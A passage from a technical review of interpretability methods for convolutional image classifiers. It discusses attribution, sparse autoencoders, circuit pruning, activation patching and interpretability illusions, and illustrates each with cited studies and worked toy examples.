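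For each photograph, the researchers calculate how much every activation in a layer contributes to the highest logit. They move the activations from a baseline to their actual values in ten steps and measure how fast the logit changes with each activation along the way. They then add up the contributions within each channel. The total is negative if the channel lowers the logit.

In early layers, channels with strong positive contributions at some positions tended to have strong negative contributions at others. In later layers this link weakened, and more channels either mainly raised or mainly lowered the logit. Contributions also became concentrated in fewer channels. Both trends are consistent with late channels providing evidence for or against a class, but they don't show that the channels contribute independently.

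The contributions add up to the output by construction, so their sum is not evidence of additivity either. In the car detector with a bias of −4, wheels and windows each supply 3, so the output is 2 when both are present and zero when only one is. As both inputs rise together from zero, the output stays at zero for two thirds of the way and then rises to 2. The method divides this rise equally, giving each input a contribution of 1. These contributions add up to the output of 2, even though neither input has any effect without the other.

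Melander and colleagues then trained a sparse autoencoder, a small network that reconstructs each photograph's list of contributions from a few learned patterns. Each pattern, or *mode*, assigns weights to a set of channels. On average, the reconstructions captured 85% of the variance in the contributions. Many modes corresponded to particular classes, even though the autoencoder received no class labels.

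To test these modes, Melander and colleagues disabled the most heavily weighted channels in the modes for one class, or kept only those channels. Disabling 2% of the channels greatly reduced accuracy on the "black widow" class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only the selected channels produced a network that could accurately classify black widows and nothing else. Groups based on contributions worked better than groups based on activations, and needed fewer channels to eliminate a class.

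The experiment separates classes from each other, but it doesn't separate the cues for a single class. The channels for "black widow" might contain separate evidence from the spider's legs, its red marking and its web, or they might detect only the complete spider. They would pass both tests in either case. Testing for separate sub-predictions would require different modes for the legs and the marking, and photographs in which only one of these is visible.

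### Aircraft parts and their surroundings

In *Analyzing Visual Aircraft Representations with Sparse Autoencoders*, Sharma (2026) looked for features that represent aircraft parts rather than classes. Sharma trained a ConvNeXt classifier to distinguish 70 families of aircraft, with 92.2% accuracy, and then trained a sparse autoencoder on the activations in its last convolutional stage. The autoencoder described the 768 channel activations at each position using a few of 8,192 features. Sharma inspected the image regions that activated each feature most strongly and found features for landing gear, cockpits, cabin windows and the struts between a biplane's wings.

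None of the eight features that Sharma selected for closer study responded to just one part. The feature for rear landing gear also responded to engines, and the features for windows sometimes included the surrounding fuselage. For three of the eight, the 50 regions that activated the feature most strongly all came from a single aircraft family (the Boeing 737, the Boeing 747 or the Dash 8). A feature that responds to landing gear only on a 737 may depend on the rest of the aircraft as well as the gear, which would make it closer to a template than to evidence from a separate part.

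Sharma tested the features in two ways, by blurring the region where a feature was strongest and by setting the feature itself to zero. The table shows averages for the eight features.

| Intervention | Drop in the correct logit | Predictions changed |
|---|---|---|
| Blur the feature's strongest patch | 0.48 | 1.5% |
| Blur that patch and its neighbours | 4.50 | 22% |
| Blur a random patch | 0.08 | 0.5% |
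| Blur a random patch and its neighbours | 1.07 | 4.5% |
| Set the feature to zero everywhere | 0.10 | 0% |

The random patches allow a rough check of whether the effects of neighbouring regions add up. A patch and its neighbours form a block of at most nine patches. If their effects were additive, blurring a random block should lower the logit by at most about 0.8 on average, even including blocks that overlap the feature's strongest patch. The measured drop of 1.07 is somewhat larger, which suggests that neighbouring patches carry partly redundant evidence. This makes sense because blurring one patch in the middle of a wing leaves the rest of the wing visible.

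Setting a feature to zero had a far smaller effect than blurring the region around it. Sharma infers that the evidence is spread over many features. Compensation elsewhere in the network is a less likely explanation, because only an averaging step and the final classifier layers come after the intervention. However, the autoencoder may have divided one cue among several features, so that removing any one of them would underestimate the cue's importance. An experiment could test whether the landing gear features form a component that carries most of that cue's effect by setting them all to zero together and comparing the result with blurring the landing gear.

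## Does a component do the same job on new inputs?

If a feature detects landing gear only on the Boeing 737, we learn little from it about how a network recognises landing gear in general. Every component in the earlier experiments might be similarly limited, because the experimenters found each one using particular images. A component transfers only if it has the same effect on other images.

### Turning 1s into 3s

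The simplest test, activation addition, takes the difference in activations between two images and adds it to the activations of other images. In 2023, a researcher tried this on two MNIST digit classifiers, both built with fully connected layers rather than convolutions. The researcher subtracted the activations for one handwritten 1 from those for one handwritten 3 to make a "3 − 1" vector. Adding this vector made the network more likely to classify other 1s as 3s, as intended, but much worse at classifying the remaining digits.

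Averaged over all pairs of digits, the loss rose from 0.089 to about 7.4 in a plain network, and from 0.086 to 6.31 in one with a skip connection. These averages exclude images of the digit that the vector was meant to suppress. Giving every digit equal probability would produce a loss of 2.30, so the altered networks often gave high probability to a wrong digit. The loss varied widely between pairs. In the network with the skip connection, it was 0.40 with the "2 − 0" vector and 28 with the "6 − 3" vector.

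A commenter objected that some increase was to be expected, because a vector that pushes every image towards "3" will also push 4s and 7s that way. The researcher agreed, but replied that adding similar vectors had hardly affected a language model's general performance. The vectors also made unrelated digits more probable. For example, adding "3 − 1" to images of 4 made "9" much more probable.

The design of the second network can explain both observations. The researcher added the vector just before the last layer, which is linear, so it changed the logits by the same amounts for every image. Those amounts are the logits for the chosen 3 minus the logits for the chosen 1. Suppose the 3 has a logit of 15 for "3", the 1 has a logit of 15 for "1", and all their other logits are zero. The vector then adds 15 to the logit for "3" and subtracts 15 from the logit for "1". An image of a 4 that had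 logits of 12 for "4" and zero for "3" now has 15 for "3", so the network classifies it as a 3. If the chosen 3 looked more like a 9 than the chosen 1 did, the vector would also raise the logit for "9" on every image.

So a vector can have the same effect on every image and still ruin the predictions. A conditional sub-prediction would do less harm because it adds evidence only when its cue is present.

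### One channel, different circuits

In a convolutional network, a single channel may also do its job by different means in different images. Hamblin, Konkle and Alvarez (2022), in *Pruning for feature preserving circuits in CNNs*, looked for the weights that individual channels depend on, mainly in a version of AlexNet trained on ImageNet with a penalty that pushes groups of weights towards zero. They scored *kernels*, small blocks of weights that each connect one channel to one channel in the next layer. To score a kernel, they multiplied its output by the rate at which the target channel changes with that output. They then kept the kernels with the largest scores and set the rest to zero.

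When Hamblin and colleagues kept only half of the relevant kernels, the activations of all 896 channels in the last three convolutional layers still had a correlation above 0.99 with the originals. Some channels needed far fewer kernels. For example, one channel in the third layer normally depends on 12,864 kernels, but they approximated it with 13 that mainly detect a magenta dot. However, they measured these correlations on the same 2,000 photographs they had used to choose the kernels, so the results don't show how well the circuits work on new photographs.

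Hamblin and colleagues then looked for smaller circuits that preserve a channel's response to only some images. One channel in the fifth layer responds to terriers' faces and to metal cylinders with horizontal lines. As they removed more kernels, the terrier circuit lost its response to metal well before its response to terriers, and the metal circuit did the reverse. If the channel were responding to a pattern that both kinds of image share but people overlook, a circuit that preserves the response to terriers should also preserve the response to metal. The two circuits shared most of their first-layer kernels and diverged in later layers.

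As a control, they divided the mixed images into two random halves and extracted a circuit for each. These circuits overlapped heavily, and each worked on the other half. So the terrier and metal circuits weren't separate merely because they came from different photographs.

In another experiment, Hamblin and colleagues tested transfer more directly, using a fourth-layer channel that responds to concentric circles. They drew quarter-circle arcs of many sizes and angles, extracted a circuit using one arc, and tested it on all the others. The circuit kept its response to arcs of other sizes at the same angle, but lost its response to arcs at other angles. A second circuit, extracted using an arc at another angle, behaved the same way, and the two circuits shared less than a tenth of their combined kernels.

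The channel thus has parts that transfer across size but not across rotation. An experimenter who tested only arcs of different sizes would conclude that one circuit explains the whole channel. Separability also requires that the response to other angles survive when the circuit for one angle is removed. Hamblin and colleagues did not test this, because they only kept circuits and discarded the rest.

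### Circuits for whole categories

In *Isolating sparse, category-computing circuits in deep neural networks*, Andrade and Konkle (2025) extended the method from channels to the 1,000 output categories of AlexNet. For each category, they ranked the weights by their estimated contribution to its logit, then removed the lowest-ranked ones until accuracy on 20 images per category fell below a threshold. They also adjusted the bias of the category's output, because removing weights can shift all its values up or down.

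To test a circuit, Andrade and Konkle replaced one category's logit in the full network with the logit computed by the circuit. The score is the share of the category's images that the network labels correctly, minus the share of other images that it wrongly assigns to the category. On 30 new images per category, the circuits scored 47.5% on average, compared with 52.3% for the full network. The average sparsity was 45.3%, and although the paper doesn't specify whether this is the share of weights kept or removed, a typical circuit contains roughly half of the network either way.

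This is good evidence that the circuits transfer to new photographs from the same collection, but much weaker evidence for separate parts, because most pairs of categories had highly similar circuits and only some had clearly different ones. Neither this test nor the earlier test of the "black widow" channels provides evidence about separate cues within a category.

### Would other photographs give the same circuit?

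If an experimenter had chosen different photographs of crocodiles, the resulting "crocodile" circuit might have contained different channels. Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, offer a way to find the channels that don't depend on this choice. In their main image experiments, the procedure works as follows:

1. The experimenter takes the images of one class and deletes each with a probability of 60%.
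2. An existing method ranks the channels in each layer by their relevance to the class and keeps the top share.
3. The experimenter repeats both steps 1,000 times with different random deletions.
4. The final circuit contains only the channels whose probability of selection is, with high confidence, above 95%.

The procedure comes with a mathematical guarantee. If p is the probability of deletion and τ is the threshold in the last step, each certified decision stays the same after any r changes to the set of images, where

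r = log(1.5 − τ) / log p, rounded down

With τ = 0.95 and p = 0.6, the formula gives 1.17, so r is 1. This means, with 99.9% confidence, that adding, removing or replacing any one image will not change the decision. The guarantee is of modest use for predicting what would happen with an entirely new set of photographs. Other settings can cover up to 59 changes, but they need larger datasets.

Anani and colleagues therefore also tested the circuits on other images. They found circuits for 100 ImageNet classes in ResNet-101, set all channels outside the circuit to zero, and ran the network on ImageNet and four datasets that differ from it. The table gives each circuit type's accuracy at its best size, with the share of channels it contains in brackets.

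| Test images | Full network | Ordinary circuits | Certified circuits |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet | 78% | 83% (70%) | 95% (34%) |
| ImageNet-A | 7% | 60% (40%) | 94% (34%) |
| OOD-CV | 20% | 73% (40%) | 93% (27%) |
| ImageNet-C | 57% | 72% (70%) | 92% (42%) |
| ImageNet-O | 81% | 93% (70%) | 98% (42%) |

Removing two thirds of the network raised accuracy on the difficult photographs in ImageNet-A from 7% to 94%, but much of that rise is probably an artefact of the test. Each circuit was tested only on images of its own class, so a "crocodile" circuit that answered "crocodile" to everything would score 100%. Removing the channels that support other classes can therefore raise the score without improving recognition. Subtracting false alarms, as Andrade and Konkle did, would correct for this. Anani and colleagues also chose the best circuit size separately for each collection, so the accuracies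 on shifted images are somewhat optimistic.

A test that doesn't use accuracy gives better evidence. They searched for the circuits again on each of the other collections and compared the results with the ImageNet circuits. Certified circuits generally overlapped more with their rediscovered versions than ordinary circuits did, especially on OOD-CV and ImageNet-A. On ImageNet-O, the overlap varied widely between classes for both types of circuit.

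However, the method may be poor at finding conditional sub-predictions. In the circuit for "digital watch", the certified channels responded to watch faces and dials, while many of the channels the method left out responded to hands and wrists, which Anani and colleagues regard as spurious cues. But a channel could reliably supply evidence for a watch whenever a wrist is visible. If only some of the photographs showed a wrist, the channel's rank would depend on which photographs remained after the random deletions. The method might then leave the channel out as unstable, even though it does the same job whenever a wrist appears.

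### The same job done twice

A component that transfers should also be available wherever the network needs its function. Csordás and colleagues tested this with a task where a network adds two pairs of numbers, a + b and c + d, and keeps only the last two digits of each sum. An efficient network would learn addition once and use it for both pairs. The researchers trained a mask to find the weights for the first sum, removed those weights, and tested both sums.

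In a fully connected network, accuracy on the first sum fell from 100% to 20%, while accuracy on the second stayed at 94%. In a recurrent network, accuracy was 2% on the first sum and 100% on the second. So the networks had mostly learned addition twice, in separate sets of weights. The method can detect reuse. When Csordás and colleagues edited a network so that both pairs reached its hidden layers in the same form, the two masks shared nearly all their weights in those layers.

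Csordás and colleagues suggest that reuse is hard to learn because a network has to supply the second pair of numbers in the form that the existing adder takes. The same weights must move the numbers without changing their representation, and ordinary training doesn't encourage this.

They found a related failure in networks that translate commands such as "jump twice" into moves. After training the networks on the whole task, the researchers trained masks on a subset in which "jump" appeared only by itself, while other commands also appeared in combinations. The resulting subnetworks did poorly on commands that combined "jump" with other words, which suggests that the networks had used special weights for those commands instead of a general rule for "twice". But the mask may instead have replaced a general mechanism for "jump" with a simpler shortcut, since the subset required nothing more.

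In their CIFAR-10 experiment on a small convolutional network and a ResNet-110, Csordás and colleagues looked for weights specialised in one class rather than for reuse. They did not include two classes that needed the same known function. If anything, the confusion of airplanes with birds and ships hints at some reuse, because the three classes may share detectors for blue backgrounds.

Convolution also guarantees one kind of reuse, since each filter applies the same weights at every position. It doesn't guarantee reuse across rotations, and the circle detector in AlexNet used mostly different kernels for arcs at different angles. Convolutional networks, too, may therefore fail to reuse weights wherever their architecture doesn't require it.

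### Swapping shape, colour and background

An experimenter can also move one property's representation from one image to another and check whether it has the expected effect. Bunnapradist tried this in *Interchange Interventions on Vision Models*, a 2024 student project, using a ResNet-18 trained first to classify ImageNet photographs and then on three invented classes. A "blicket" was a circle and a square on yellow, a "dax" was a circle and a triangle on pink, and a "wug" was a square and a triangle on blue. Each shape always had its own colour, so the background, the shapes' colours and their outlines were each enough to identify the class.

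The method, *distributed alignment search*, patches several directions at once. It learns a rotation of the activations that places the property of interest on some of the new axes, then copies only the values on those axes from the source run to the base run. For a colour swap, for example, the source image might be a blicket whose square was red, the colour of triangles, instead of green. The swap succeeded if the network then answered "dax", the class with a red shape and a purple circle.

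Swaps succeeded 95% of the time for background colour, 76% for shape colour and 68% for shape type. Bunnapradist concludes that the network relied most on the background, and acknowledges that the dataset encouraged this shortcut. This fits the finding that networks tend to rely on the easiest cue to learn. However, the network may have used all three properties. If the background alone determined the answer, swapping a shape's colour should almost always have failed, because the background still indicated the original class.

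The success rates are weaker evidence of transfer to new images. The study trained each rotation to produce the desired answers, used only 60 pairs of images for each property, and describes no separate test set. A rotation can fit so few pairs without representing the property in general. The study also didn't check whether a colour swap left the representation of shape unchanged, so it doesn't show that the properties occupy separate components.

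### New combinations of familiar attributes

A blicket with a red square is a new combination of familiar attributes. Such combinations are a demanding test of transfer, because a network can't recognise them by matching the whole image to one it has seen before. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, trained ResNet-50 networks to report two attributes of an image, such as colour and shape. They trained the networks on some of the possible combinations and tested them on the rest.

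With three values of each attribute and two training combinations for each value, the networks were nearly perfect on familiar combinations but much worse on new ones. On coloured digits, accuracy at naming the digit dropped by about 78%. In every dataset, accuracy on at least one attribute dropped much less, by between 3% and 17%. These results probably overstate the networks' accuracy, because the researchers used the test images to choose when to stop training.

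Training on more of the possible combinations helped a great deal. Uselis and colleagues describe three phases:

| Share of combinations in training | Can a linear classifier recover each attribute? | Are the activations additive? | Accuracy on new combinations |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 10% | Less than 80% of the time | No | About chance |
| 25–75% | Almost always | Partly | 60–80% |
| Over 75% | Almost always | Mostly | Over 90% on most datasets |

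Additive activations are the sum of one vector for each attribute, so u(red square) = u(red) + u(square). For two colours and two shapes, this means that

u(blue circle) = u(blue square) + u(red circle) − u(red square)

The activations for a blue circle then follow from those for the other three combinations. If the last layer is linear, the interaction between colour and shape in the logits is also zero. Uselis and colleagues prove that if the activations are perfectly additive and the attribute vectors are sufficiently independent, two combinations for each value are enough to train a linear classifier that gets every other combination right.

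By contrast, training on up to four times as many images of the same combinations helped little, and accuracy on new combinations still fell by 60–80%. But each colour in this experiment appeared with only one shape, so colour and shape were perfectly correlated, and the network could not have learned to tell them apart from any number of extra images. Repeating the experiment with each colour and each shape in two combinations would be a fairer test of how much the number of images matters.

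Large networks trained on other data do better. Uselis and colleagues estimated the attribute vectors of models such as CLIP and DINOv2 from two attribute combinations per value, then used those vectors to classify the remaining combinations. In every dataset, the best model identified at least one attribute more than 90% of the time. No model reached the perfect accuracy that fully additive activations would allow.

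### Why separate parts can still give wrong answers

A network with a separate component for each attribute may still mishandle new combinations of attributes, because the later layers have to combine the components' outputs and training may not determine how. Suppose two networks each have separate components for wheels and windows, and no training image shows both. In each network, the "car" logit is 1 with neither cue, 4 with wheels alone and 3 with windows alone. For an image with both, one network might add the two contributions to the baseline and give 6, while the other might take the larger logit and give 4. The components are equally separable in both networks, and both rules fit the training images equally well.

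*Compositional Generalization via Forced Rendering of Disentangled Latents* (2025) shows a failure of this kind. Its networks received a point's horizontal and vertical coordinates as separate inputs and had to draw a bright spot at that point. Many failed on new combinations of coordinates. Their later layers had replaced the separate coordinates with memorised training images, which they overlaid to produce new pictures.

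Image models designed to separate attributes have had similar trouble. Montero, Bowers and Malhotra (2024), in *Successes and Limitations of Object-centric Models at Compositional Generalisation*, say that such models generalise very little to new combinations of the attributes in a dataset. Models that represent each object separately did better, including on new combinations of one object's properties. *Scalable Evaluation and Neural Models for Compositional Generalization* (2025) cites memorisation and shortcuts as reasons why compositional representations aren't enough for generalisation, but notes that separating attributes has helped in some settings.

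Attributes sometimes interact. A small body suggests a puppy if the dog is a Labrador, but not if it is a chihuahua. A network that adds separate evidence from size and breed may therefore misjudge the dog's age, even if both components work perfectly. *TPR-Attention for Combinatorial Generalization* (2026) cites evidence that models that separate attributes well can fail when those attributes interact, and describes the link between separation and generalisation as still unclear.

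### Why correct answers don't prove separate parts

Accuracy on new combinations does not show that a network predicts in separate parts, either. In the middle phase of Uselis and colleagues' experiments, networks classified 60–80% of new combinations correctly before their activations had become strongly additive. Even a network that classifies every combination correctly can lack separate channels for each attribute. As in the earlier examples of mixed channels, two channels might carry c + s and c − s, where c is the evidence about colour and s the evidence about shape. A linear layer can recover both attributes correctly for any combination, but disabling either channel impairs both predictions.

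Theory suggests that a model's correct behaviour can sometimes reveal its internal structure. In *Compositional Generalization Requires Linear, Orthogonal Representations in Vision Embedding Models*, Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2026) set out three requirements for generalising to new combinations of attributes (divisibility, transferability and stability). They prove that, under standard training, the activations of a model that meets all three must be sums of one vector per attribute, with the vectors for different attributes at right angles. They found this structure only partly present in CLIP, SigLIP and DINO, and models with more of it generalised better.

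The proof connects a network's behaviour to its structure, but it doesn't establish that colour and shape use separate channels. The two mixed channels satisfy its conclusion, because colour raises or lowers both channels together, shape raises one while lowering the other, and these two patterns of change are at right angles. Correct answers on a limited set of new combinations also don't establish that a network meets the three requirements. The result concerns the final representation, so earlier layers may compute colour and shape with the same channels.

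Activation patching could test transfer on the same grid of attributes. The experimenter would find the colour directions using only combinations from training, then copy the activations along them from an image of a red square into one of a blue circle, a combination absent from training. If the component transfers, the network should now classify the image as a red circle. It should also classify the circle's shape correctly when the experimenter disables the colour directions. Uselis and colleagues measured the geometry of the activations but did not intervene on them in this way.

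## When does patching mislead about separate components?

Patching can produce exactly the expected change in a network's output through a part of the network that plays no role in ordinary predictions. For example, a test of transfer on red squares and blue circles begins with a search for the directions that carry colour. Even if patching along those directions makes the network classify a blue circle as a red one, the network may not use them to represent colour when it makes ordinary predictions.

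### A direction that works but does nothing

Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, explain how this happens and call it an interpretability illusion. Their argument fits a small invented car classifier. The network has a block with two channels, a and b, and a skip connection that carries the wheel evidence s past the block. The "car" logit is

1 + s + 2b

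With wheels in the image, s = 4 and (a, b) = (4, 0). Without wheels, s = 0 and (a, b) = (0, 0). Channel a varies with the wheels but has no effect on the logit. Channel b would affect the logit, but it is zero on every real image, so Makelov and colleagues would call it *dormant*. The wheels therefore affect the logit only through the skip connection, and the block contributes nothing.

Now suppose the experimenter patches along v = (0.71, 0.71), the direction halfway between the two channels. In an insertion patch, the source activations minus the base activations are (4, 0). The part of this difference along v is (2, 2), so the patch raises b from 0 to 2 and the logit from 1 to 5.

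| Patch | Channels after insertion | Logit | Channels after removal | Logit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | (0, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 5 |
| Channel a | (4, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| Channel b | (0, 0) | 1 | (4, 0) | 5 |
| Both channels | (4, 0) | 1 | (0, 0) | 5 |
| Direction v | (2, 2) | 5 | (2, −2) | 1 |

Patching along v recovers 100% of the gap in both directions, as patching a perfect wheel component would. The patch converts variation in a, which doesn't affect the output, into activity in b, which does. Patching both channels in full leaves the output unchanged because b is zero in both images.

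Distributed alignment search, the method that swapped colours and shapes between blickets and daxes, is especially likely to find such directions because it selects directions by their effect on the output. Makelov and colleagues prove that an equal mixture of the two kinds of direction, like v, has the largest effect.

### The evidence from GPT-2

Makelov and colleagues found a real example in GPT-2 small when it completes sentences about John giving something to Mary. The two sentences in each pair differed only in which name came first. Earlier research had found that some components pass this information to others through the *residual stream*, the running total that each block adds its output to. A fully connected block between these components seemed to play almost no part. Makelov and colleagues used distributed alignment search to find one direction inside this block and another in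 the residual stream after it.

The table shows what percentage of the logit difference between the right and wrong names each patch removed. Above 100%, the wrong name has the higher logit on average.

| What the patch replaces | Inside the block | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| All activations | −8% | 124% |
| The direction found by the search | 47% | 141% |
| Only the part of it that later components use | 14% | 128% |
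| Only the part that they ignore | 0% | 14% |

(For the residual stream, the last two rows consider only the three components that use the signal most.)

Inside the block, patching a single direction has a large effect, although patching the whole block has a slight opposite effect. Removing the part of the direction that later layers ignore eliminates most of its effect, as expected if the effect is an illusion. In the residual stream, the first three patches have similar effects, which is good evidence that the direction there is genuine.

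Makelov and colleagues tested the directions on new names, objects and sentence patterns, so overfitting doesn't explain the result. They also repeated the search in a block with random weights and found a direction with an even larger effect. This suggests that the illusory direction exists because of the block's position in the network, regardless of what the block has learned. In the larger GPT-2 XL, they found that patching certain directions changed the model's answers about facts, such as which city the Eiffel Tower is in, although patching the whole layer had a negligible effect.

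### Is it really an illusion?

The car classifier can also be described using the sum and difference of a and b, rather than a and b themselves. Both the sum and the difference vary with the wheels and affect the logit, but on real images their effects cancel exactly. Patching along v changes only the sum, so the effects no longer cancel. Under this description, the block does contain a wheel signal, and the patch reveals it.

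Makelov and colleagues accept that they can't conclusively rule out this view for any particular block, but they think it is unlikely to hold in general. Their argument implies that almost every block between two communicating components has such a direction, and it would be surprising if all of these blocks took part in the computation.

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, object that even intuitive and desirable explanations can meet the definition of an illusion. A test based on that definition can therefore reject explanations that Makelov and colleagues would accept. They also attribute the illusions found in practice to the way Makelov and colleagues trained and evaluated the directions. Atticus Geiger is an author of both the reply and the conference version of the original paper, Makelov, Lange and colleagues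 (2024).

The first objection has some merit. In the original paper's toy network, the illusory direction becomes the genuine one when the hidden layer is described with rotated axes, as its authors acknowledge. Calling a direction illusory therefore assumes that blocks are the right units for an explanation. The second objection is less reassuring, because an experimenter who searches for directions in the same way can expect the same artefacts.

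### Which convolutional networks are at risk?

All these experiments used language models, but the illusion requires only one direction that doesn't affect later layers and another that does but doesn't change with the cue. The architecture sets the minimum number of directions that have no effect. GPT-2 small's block has 3,072 hidden activations and 768 outputs, so at least 2,304 directions have no effect. ConvNeXt-T's blocks have a similar shape, with 384 hidden channels feeding 96 outputs in the first stage, so at least 288 directions have no effect at each position. ResNet-50's blocks widen at the end, from 64 channels to 256 in the first stage, so every direction can have an effect.

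Patching is more likely to mislead in the final layer of a classifier with few classes. A ResNet-18 averages each of its 512 final channels over the image, then computes its logits from those averages. With three classes, at least 509 independent directions in the averages have no effect on the logits. The network trained on blickets, daxes and wugs was a classifier of this kind. A search in its final layer could have found a direction that combined an unused trace of shape with something that changes the predicted class, and swaps along that direction would have looked successful.

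### Activations that no image produces

After the patch along v, channel b takes a value it never takes on a real image. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* calls such activations *divergent* and treats the illusion as one case of a wider problem.

Divergence is harmless to many claims if later layers ignore it. If W is the next layer's weight matrix and the patch adds a vector d for which Wd = 0, then W(h + d) = Wh, and the rest of the computation is unaffected. It is harmful if it activates a pathway that is silent on real inputs. The paper gives an example with three hidden units and a ReLU, where the network answers "A" if the units' sum is above zero. One unit is

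ReLU(h₁ + h₂ − h₃ − h₄)

and is zero for every real input of either class. For one input of class B, the activations are (0, 0, 1, 0). Adding the average difference between the classes, (0.5, 0.5, 0, −0.5), gives (0.5, 0.5, 1, −0.5), and the network answers "A". But the two units that normally identify class A stay at zero, and the normally silent unit supplies the whole score of 0.5. An experimenter who looked only at the answer would think the intervention had found how the network recognises A.

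Divergence can also have a delayed effect. In a version of the example with a third class, C, the newly active unit does no harm until a context signal reaches 0.75. The network then outputs "C", although a signal that weak would never produce this output in normal operation. Testing in only a few contexts would miss the problem.

Unusual activations caused by patching may be acceptable if the claim is only that later layers respond to a direction, but they are a much greater problem for a claim about how the network classifies ordinary photographs.

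To find out how common divergence is, the researchers compared natural and altered activations in Llama language models. They used the earth mover's distance, which is the average distance that the points in one set would have to move to match another set. Adding average differences, reconstructing activations with a sparse autoencoder and patching learned directions all produced activations that were farther from natural ones than natural activations were from each other. Divergence is therefore common, but this doesn't show that the conclusions drawn with these methods were wrong.

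Their proposed remedy adds a term to the search for directions:

½ |ĥ − h*|² − ½ cos(ĥ, h*)

Here ĥ is the patched activation vector, and h* is the average of natural activations that already have the intended combination of properties. For a patch meant to produce a red circle, h* would come from images of red circles. In a Llama model, a small weight on this term reduced the divergence without making the patches less successful. In a small artificial classification task, a modified version of the term reduced the distance along the relevant directions from 0.032 to 0.007, and the directions worked better on classes left out of the search.

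The term discourages all divergence, harmless or not. According to the paper, a smaller distance does not guarantee that silent pathways stay silent. The term also requires natural examples of the intended combination, which may not exist if two cues always occur together.

### Splicing channels from two images

Patching whole channels involves no search for directions, but it can also produce impossible activations. Suppose the natural values of two channels fill a circle of radius 1 around zero. One image gives (1, 0) and another gives (0, 1). Patching the first channel's value from the first image into the second gives (1, 1), which is 1.41 from the centre and outside the circle.

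*Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* proves more generally that every possible splice stays within the natural range only if every value of each channel can occur with every combination of values in the others. This condition is unlikely to hold in an image classifier, where a strong response to wheels usually accompanies strong responses to other parts of vehicles.

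The theorem considers splices between any two inputs, but an experimenter can choose safer ones. If two photographs of a car differ only in the wheels, patching every channel the wheels affect in a layer from the second photograph into the first exactly reproduces the second's activations. Patching can mislead when it includes only some of those channels or when the images also differ in other ways. In the maze experiments, for example, if the cheese-tracking channels had carried any traces of the walls, the patched activations would have contained evidence of two mazes at once.

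Even patching whole channels can produce something like the subspace illusion. If two channels always have equal values and opposite effects on the output, their effects cancel, but patching only one of them ends the cancellation and may change the prediction. The paper describes such exact cancellation as unlikely in practical networks.

In convolutional networks with ReLU, a simple check is to record which activations in later layers are above zero across many real images, and see whether the patch activates any that stayed at zero on all of those images. Where possible, the experimenter should also make the spliced image, for example by pasting the wheels of one car onto another, and compare its activations with the patched ones.

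### A second-order correction for attribution patching

To correct the straight-line estimate that attribution patching gives, Zhang and Wang add the next term of the expansion:

effect ≈ g · δ + ½ δᵀHδ

Here δ is the change in the component's activations, g is the gradient of the output, and H now contains the output's second derivatives with respect to those activations. If the output is the square of one activation and the patch changes that activation from 1 to 3, the true effect is 9 − 1 = 8. The first term gives 2 × 2 = 4, and the second gives the remaining 4.

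Dividing the size of the second term by the size of the first gives a reliability score. The straight-line estimate should be accurate when the score is near 0, but the error may be as large as the estimate when the score is near 1. Zhang and Wang propose estimating every component's effect with attribution patching and correcting only those with high scores. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and apply the formula at each. With five steps, this reduced the error by up to 82% in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model.

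Some earlier corrections fall short because they use only the curvature of the component's own activation function. The curvature of the whole network was 2 to 66 times larger and almost uncorrelated with it (r = 0.04). Correcting with the activation function's curvature produced errors above 750%.

The reliability score can be misleading in a ReLU classifier such as ResNet-50, where the second term is almost always zero. For the car detector with a bias of −4, attribution patching predicts that removing the wheels will lower the output by 3, when the actual fall is 2. Yet the score is zero, so the estimate appears perfectly reliable. Dividing the patch into steps still helps, because the gradient is zero once the ReLU switches off. Five equal steps would predict a fall of 2.4.

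The correction should work better for ConvNeXt, because its activation function is smooth. For two components, the expansion also contains the term δ₁ᵀH₁₂δ₂, which estimates their interaction. Ordinary attribution patching always treats this interaction as zero. Zhang and Wang omit the term because calculating it for every pair would take too much computation, but an experimenter with only two candidate components could calculate it.

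### Different circuits for one mechanism

Finding different circuits for wheels in two sets of photographs does not necessarily mean that the network recognises wheels in two ways. Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) tested this kind of inference on five Pythia language models in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. The task was to copy from earlier in a sequence, so after "A B C D … A B C" the model should answer "D". They divided the vocabulary of words and word fragments into four bands by frequency, and added a fifth, control condition with a natural mixture. Three searches per condition in each model gave 75 circuits.

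The circuits for different bands contained different connections, and the circuits for rare items were larger. But connections found in only one band's circuit also helped in the other bands. In all but the smallest model, the connections shared by most bands recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Activations from one band could also replace those from another. Even repeated searches within the same band gave different circuits that did the same job. Bayat Makou and colleagues conclude that the search finds one of many equivalent sets of connections.

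To check that their tests could detect a real difference, they also trained small transformers to follow one of two rules depending on a cue, and confirmed by ablation that six of them used different components for each rule. The tests detected the difference in these models. But in the copying task, the tests could miss accuracy advantages smaller than 0.013 to 0.026, depending on the model, and they did not cover features inside a component.

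A circuit's accuracy also depends on how much of the network the experimenter keeps. Accuracy rose by up to 85 percentage points when every outgoing connection of each selected component was kept, instead of only the connections the search had chosen. In a convolutional network, keeping whole channels is similar to keeping every outgoing connection, and keeping individual kernels is similar to keeping only the chosen ones.

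The explanation doesn't depend on language. If several connections can do the same job, a search that removes connections one by one may keep different ones when the inputs differ slightly. The low overlap between the "number" masks in *Break It Down* hints that this happens in convolutional networks too. Hamblin and colleagues' circuits for terriers and metal cylinders are better evidence of different mechanisms, because neither circuit transferred to the other's images.

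### Scores that prefer the worse circuit

Researchers usually judge a circuit by keeping it, replacing everything else, and measuring how closely the output matches the full network's. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether the better of two equal-sized circuits gets the better score. They started with circuits already identified in language models and with a set of small models built with known mechanisms, then randomly swapped some components for others. For each pair of circuits, they compared the scores with how often each circuit gave the full model's answer on new inputs.

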